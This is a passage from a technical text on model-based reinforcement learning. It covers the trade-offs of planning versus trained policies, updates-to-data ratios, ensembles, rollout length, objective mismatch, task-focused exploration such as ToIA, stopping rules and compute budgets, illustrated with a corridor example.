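An agent that searches before each action can respond immediately to a new observation or reward function. A trained policy needs only one pass through a network per action, but the agent has to retrain it when the model or the reward changes. During exploration the reward changes constantly, because the intrinsic reward shrinks wherever the agent collects data. A trained policy is most useful when the agent will use it many times before the next change.

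The time spent on a model may not be worthwhile if interactions are easy to collect. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared Newt, a world-model agent, with MR.Q, which learns a representation of states but does not plan or simulate. Both had 10 million real steps, and MR.Q reached higher scores after far fewer hours of training.

World models have also become faster to train. The model in *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which does not reconstruct images, trains in 4.4 hours per million steps, compared with 7.0 for a version of DreamerV3 on the same graphics card. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) describes a world model that trains in 1.5 hours on a single A100 and achieves good scores on an Atari benchmark limited to 100,000 interactions.

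### Updates per real step

An agent can also learn more from each interaction by training on it repeatedly. The updates-to-data ratio $\sigma$ is the number of training updates per real step. Rybkin and colleagues found that the data needed to reach a given score follow

$$D(\sigma)\approx D_{\min}+\Big(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each task. No amount of retraining reduces the data below $D_{\min}$. Computation is proportional to $\sigma D(\sigma)$ times the size of the network and of each training batch.

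Suppose $D_{\min}$ is 100,000 steps, $\beta$ is 100,000 and $\alpha$ is 1. With one update per step, the agent needs 200,000 steps and 200,000 updates. With four updates per step, it needs 125,000 steps and 500,000 updates. With 16, it needs 106,250 steps and 1.7 million updates. Going from one update per step to four saves 75,000 steps and adds 300,000 updates, while going from four to 16 saves only 18,750 steps and adds 1.2 million updates.

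Increasing the ratio carelessly can make an agent worse, because it overfits to old data or loses its ability to learn from new data. Rybkin and colleagues countered this by using smaller batches and lower learning rates at higher ratios. They tested agents that learn action values without a transition model, so the constants may differ for model learning. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) also treats network size as a choice, since a larger network and extra updates both draw on the same computation budget. In practice, designers often choose a round number. Sukhija and colleagues used five updates per step in their tests with physical states, which was an untuned compromise between computation and data.

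### Ensemble size and rollout length

Adding networks to an ensemble soon stops helping much. Caron and colleagues used five, seven or ten networks and saw no appreciable improvement beyond ten. *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that one network did worse than three, but three, five and seven performed about equally. Those agents learned offline, from a fixed dataset, so they did not need the ensemble to choose where to explore. An exploring agent has more reason to spend computation on extra networks, because they make it less likely that the networks will agree by chance about untried actions.

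Longer rollouts let an agent look further ahead, but they also accumulate error. More planning can even lead to worse decisions, because a planner that searches hard enough may find actions that look good only because the model is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. Most methods therefore limit rollouts to between 1 and 20 steps, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common compromise, which is to start many short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited. Together they cover the relevant states without any one going far from the data.

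Better models allow longer rollouts. In offline tests in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with one-step models usually did best with rollouts of one or two steps, while a model that predicts a whole sequence at once still worked well at 31 steps. But the gain over much shorter sequences was marginal, so the final results used sequences of eight steps. An agent can also stop each rollout when the model's estimated uncertainty becomes too high, but this works only if that uncertainty grows with the model's errors.

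### Better predictions without better control

A more accurate model may not be worth having, although all of these choices assume it is. In the corridor, suppose Forward in room 10 gives the only reward. One model predicts that Back always turns the lamp red, which misplaces half the probability in 12 of the 24 rows. A second model is correct except that it predicts Forward in room 9 will leave the agent in place. The second model is six times more accurate by average total variation, but the agent reaches the reward only if it plans with the first.

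Training mainly improves a model's predictions of typical transitions, but a planner may depend on a few unusual ones. Lambert and colleagues introduced the term "objective mismatch" for this problem in 2020. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested it by training existing world models for five more passes through the data. On the block-pushing task, the first pass cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four passes reduced the error further but left success almost unchanged. Across the 15 models saved after the first pass or later, the correlation between prediction error and planning success was −0.010.

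Agents starting from positions with little training data succeeded less than 90% of the time, so there was still room for improvement. The relationship between model error and planning success was just as irregular across tasks. A 93% cut in error on a navigation task lowered planning success by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the noise, while a 40% cut on block pushing raised it by 4.9 points. However, the 15 models differed in error by only about 15%, and each evaluation used 50 trajectories, too few to detect changes smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The near-zero correlation therefore does not rule out a small benefit from lower error.

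*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained language-model agents to predict either the correct next observation or a deliberately mismatched one. In simulated household tasks, higher prediction accuracy again did not necessarily improve performance, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training itself.

Accuracy does help in other cases. *ε-WM* (2026) compared models using the same planner on a simulated robot with failing joints, and the most accurate model also produced the highest return. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), predicting the result of up to ten actions at once both reduced error and improved control. Predicting the result of 25 actions reduced error further but did not improve control, because choosing among such long sequences was too hard.

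One remedy is to change what the model learns. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes losses that give more weight to errors that change a policy's value, states where the policy is still improving, or features that matter for a goal. Another is to change which data the agent collects.

### Exploring for one task

Learning an accurate model of the whole environment is wasteful when the agent knows its task and most of the environment is irrelevant to it. In the corridor with a reward in room 10, the lamp's odds do not affect the best plan, so learning them has no value, but an information-gain agent would still spend most of its steps doing so.

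In 2022, Mehta and colleagues proposed a more selective objective called trajectory information planning. The agent seeks information about the best trajectory for the task instead of about the dynamics as a whole. If the door between rooms 9 and 10 may be locked, trying it reveals which trajectory is best, but pressing Back at the start does not. The method has to solve the task repeatedly for different possible models. *CIG* also notes that the method relies on Gaussian processes and is restricted to low-dimensional states.

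*Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Aoki, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a less demanding method for vehicles, ToIA (Task-Oriented Information Acquisition). The controller simulates 32 random variations of its current plan, each 80 steps long, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score better. It already has a rough model of the vehicle and uses Gaussian processes to learn the terrain effects that this model misses.

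For each simulated path, ToIA calculates how much an observation at an early step $p$ would reduce uncertainty at a later step $q$ on the same path:

$$\Delta\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\Sigma(q,p)^2}{\Sigma(p,p)+\sigma^2}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the Gaussian process's current covariance and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. If both steps have a variance of 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, a covariance of 0.9 gives a reduction of 0.80, while a covariance of 0.3 gives only 0.09. The controller can compute this reduction in advance because it depends on where the vehicle will be, not on what it will observe there. The controller then multiplies the score by a weight that falls as the path's cost rises. A path whose cost is 5 units above the best path's gets about 37% of that path's weight.

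Aoki and colleagues tested each method on 135 simulated drives across rough ground, each with a ten-second limit for reaching the goal. With frequent learning, the vehicle stored every observation and updated its model every five commands. With infrequent learning, it stored observations and updated its model only every ten commands.

| Method | Success, frequent learning | Success, infrequent learning |
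|---|---|---|
| Rough model, no learning | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Learning without seeking information | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Seeking uncertain states | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Seeking information along the whole path | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| ToIA without the task weight | 77.0% | 67.4% |
| ToIA | 91.9% | 95.6% |

Learning without regard to the task was worse than not learning at all. Aoki and colleagues suggest that a correction based on too little relevant data can be less accurate than no correction. In one drive they examined closely, ToIA had larger prediction errors than the other methods early on and smaller ones as it approached the goal. ToIA ran within the 50 milliseconds available for each command, but refitting the Gaussian processes would become too slow as data accumulated. The tests used simulated terrain effects without noise, and the vehicle had a map of slopes and ground types.

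A model built for one task can be poor for the next, as H-UCRL's results on new tasks showed. When an R-max agent in the corridor finds the reward in room 10 after 30 steps, only one of the 24 state-action pairs is known. If the reward then moves to pressing Back in room 5, the agent needs at least 120 more steps to test that action 20 times. Ten tasks that each reward Back in a different numbered room would take at least 1,300 steps, almost as many as exploring everything at the start. Exploring for one task at a time therefore saves the most steps when few tasks will follow, and it fails if the agent can no longer explore when a new task arrives.

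### When to stop exploring

RF-UCRL's stopping rule would keep an agent exploring the corridor far longer than necessary. Designers usually set a simpler limit, such as the ten-episode schedule that Sukhija and colleagues used on their car. A fixed schedule is easy to use but requires a good guess at how long exploration will take.

A better rule compares the benefit of another observation with its price. Suppose an error of $e$ in the lamp's odds would cost the agent $100e$ on later tasks, and each press of Back costs $c$. After $n$ presses the typical error is $0.5/\sqrt n$, so the total cost is

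$$cn+\frac{50}{\sqrt n}$$

which is smallest when $n=(25/c)^{2/3}$. If a press costs 0.01, the agent should stop after about 184 presses. If it costs 1, the agent should stop after about nine. It is worth accepting an error more than four times as large when interactions are a hundred times as expensive.

The calculation treats the lamp's odds as fixed. If they can change, old observations become less useful, and an agent that has stopped exploring will notice only the changes that affect what it is already doing. An agent collecting a reward in room 10 would notice if the reward disappeared, but not if a larger one appeared in room 3.

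### Environments that keep changing

Replanning does not make up for an outdated model. When Zhang and colleagues made the block slide further than it had in training, agents that replanned at every step completed between 4 and 23 of the 64 tasks, depending on the change, while a planner using the exact simulator still completed between 44 and 56.

Gajane and colleagues designed the MNM algorithm for environments whose transition probabilities change abruptly at unknown times. In its building phase, the agent finds routes to all states within a chosen distance. The agent cannot reliably detect a change until it has a complete set of routes to check, and data from before a change could spoil the result. MNM therefore starts new copies of the learning algorithm at intervals and divides time among them. After $b^2$ periods, it has started $b$ copies and run each for $b$ periods. If a copy needs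 100 periods to finish, the building phase can take about 10,000 periods.

The agent then enters a checking phase, in which it keeps testing its routes and running fresh copies of the learner. If too many recent checks fail, it starts building again. With $F$ different versions of the environment, the number of steps on which the agent lacks good routes is at most of order $F^2$. This count excludes checks made while the routes are still correct, although those checks also use interactions. Like UcbExplore, MNM needs a reset action.

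In the corridor, a check that tries all 24 state-action pairs once takes at least 68 steps. An agent that runs this check every 1,000 steps spends about 7% of its time checking and discovers a newly blocked door after about 500 steps on average. Checking every 10,000 steps takes less than 1% of its time but lengthens the average delay to about 5,000 steps. A change in the lamp's odds would take longer to detect, because a single unexpected colour could also occur under the old odds.

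### A budget for the corridor

Suppose an agent must test every state-action pair in the corridor 20 times, which gives a typical error of 0.11 in the lamp's odds. Without planning, it can choose actions at even odds or choose Forward ten times in eleven. The second method needs at least 5,700 steps on average, because only about one press of Back in 26 happens in room 9. An R-max agent needs about 1,360 steps. It can replan at every step or only when it has learned all the actions in a state, which happens 12 times.

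The table compares a slow robot, where a step takes 10 seconds and computing a plan takes 0.01 seconds, with a fast simulator, where a step takes 0.1 milliseconds and computing a plan takes one second. Value iteration on twelve states takes much less than a second, so the one-second figure represents the time a large neural planner would need.

| Method | Steps | Plans | Slow robot | Fast simulator |
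|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | at least 41,000 | 0 | 114 hours | 4.1 seconds |
| Forward ten times in eleven | at least 5,700 | 0 | 16 hours | 0.6 seconds |
| R-max, 12 plans | 1,360 | 12 | 3.8 hours | 12.1 seconds |
| R-max, a plan at every step | 1,360 | 1,360 | 3.8 hours | 23 minutes |
| R-max, only the reward in room 10 | 30 | 1 | 5 minutes | 1 second |

On the robot, planning takes almost no time and saves at least 12 hours. In the simulator, planning takes more time than anything else. The 12 plans save at least 4,300 steps compared with favouring Forward, so they are worthwhile if one plan takes less time than about 360 steps. Replanning at every step doesn't help in either case, because the R-max model changes only when a state-action pair becomes known.

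The time needed for greater accuracy differs just as much. Halving the error requires four times as many visits, which would raise the R-max agent's time on the robot from 3.8 hours to 15. In the simulator, the agent that favours Forward could press Back in room 9 about 420 times in the 12 seconds that the R-max agent takes, which would give a typical error of 0.024. But its designer would have to know in advance which action to favour. If the robot's only task is to collect the reward in room 10, it can stop after five minutes, with 23 of the 24 pairs still unknown.
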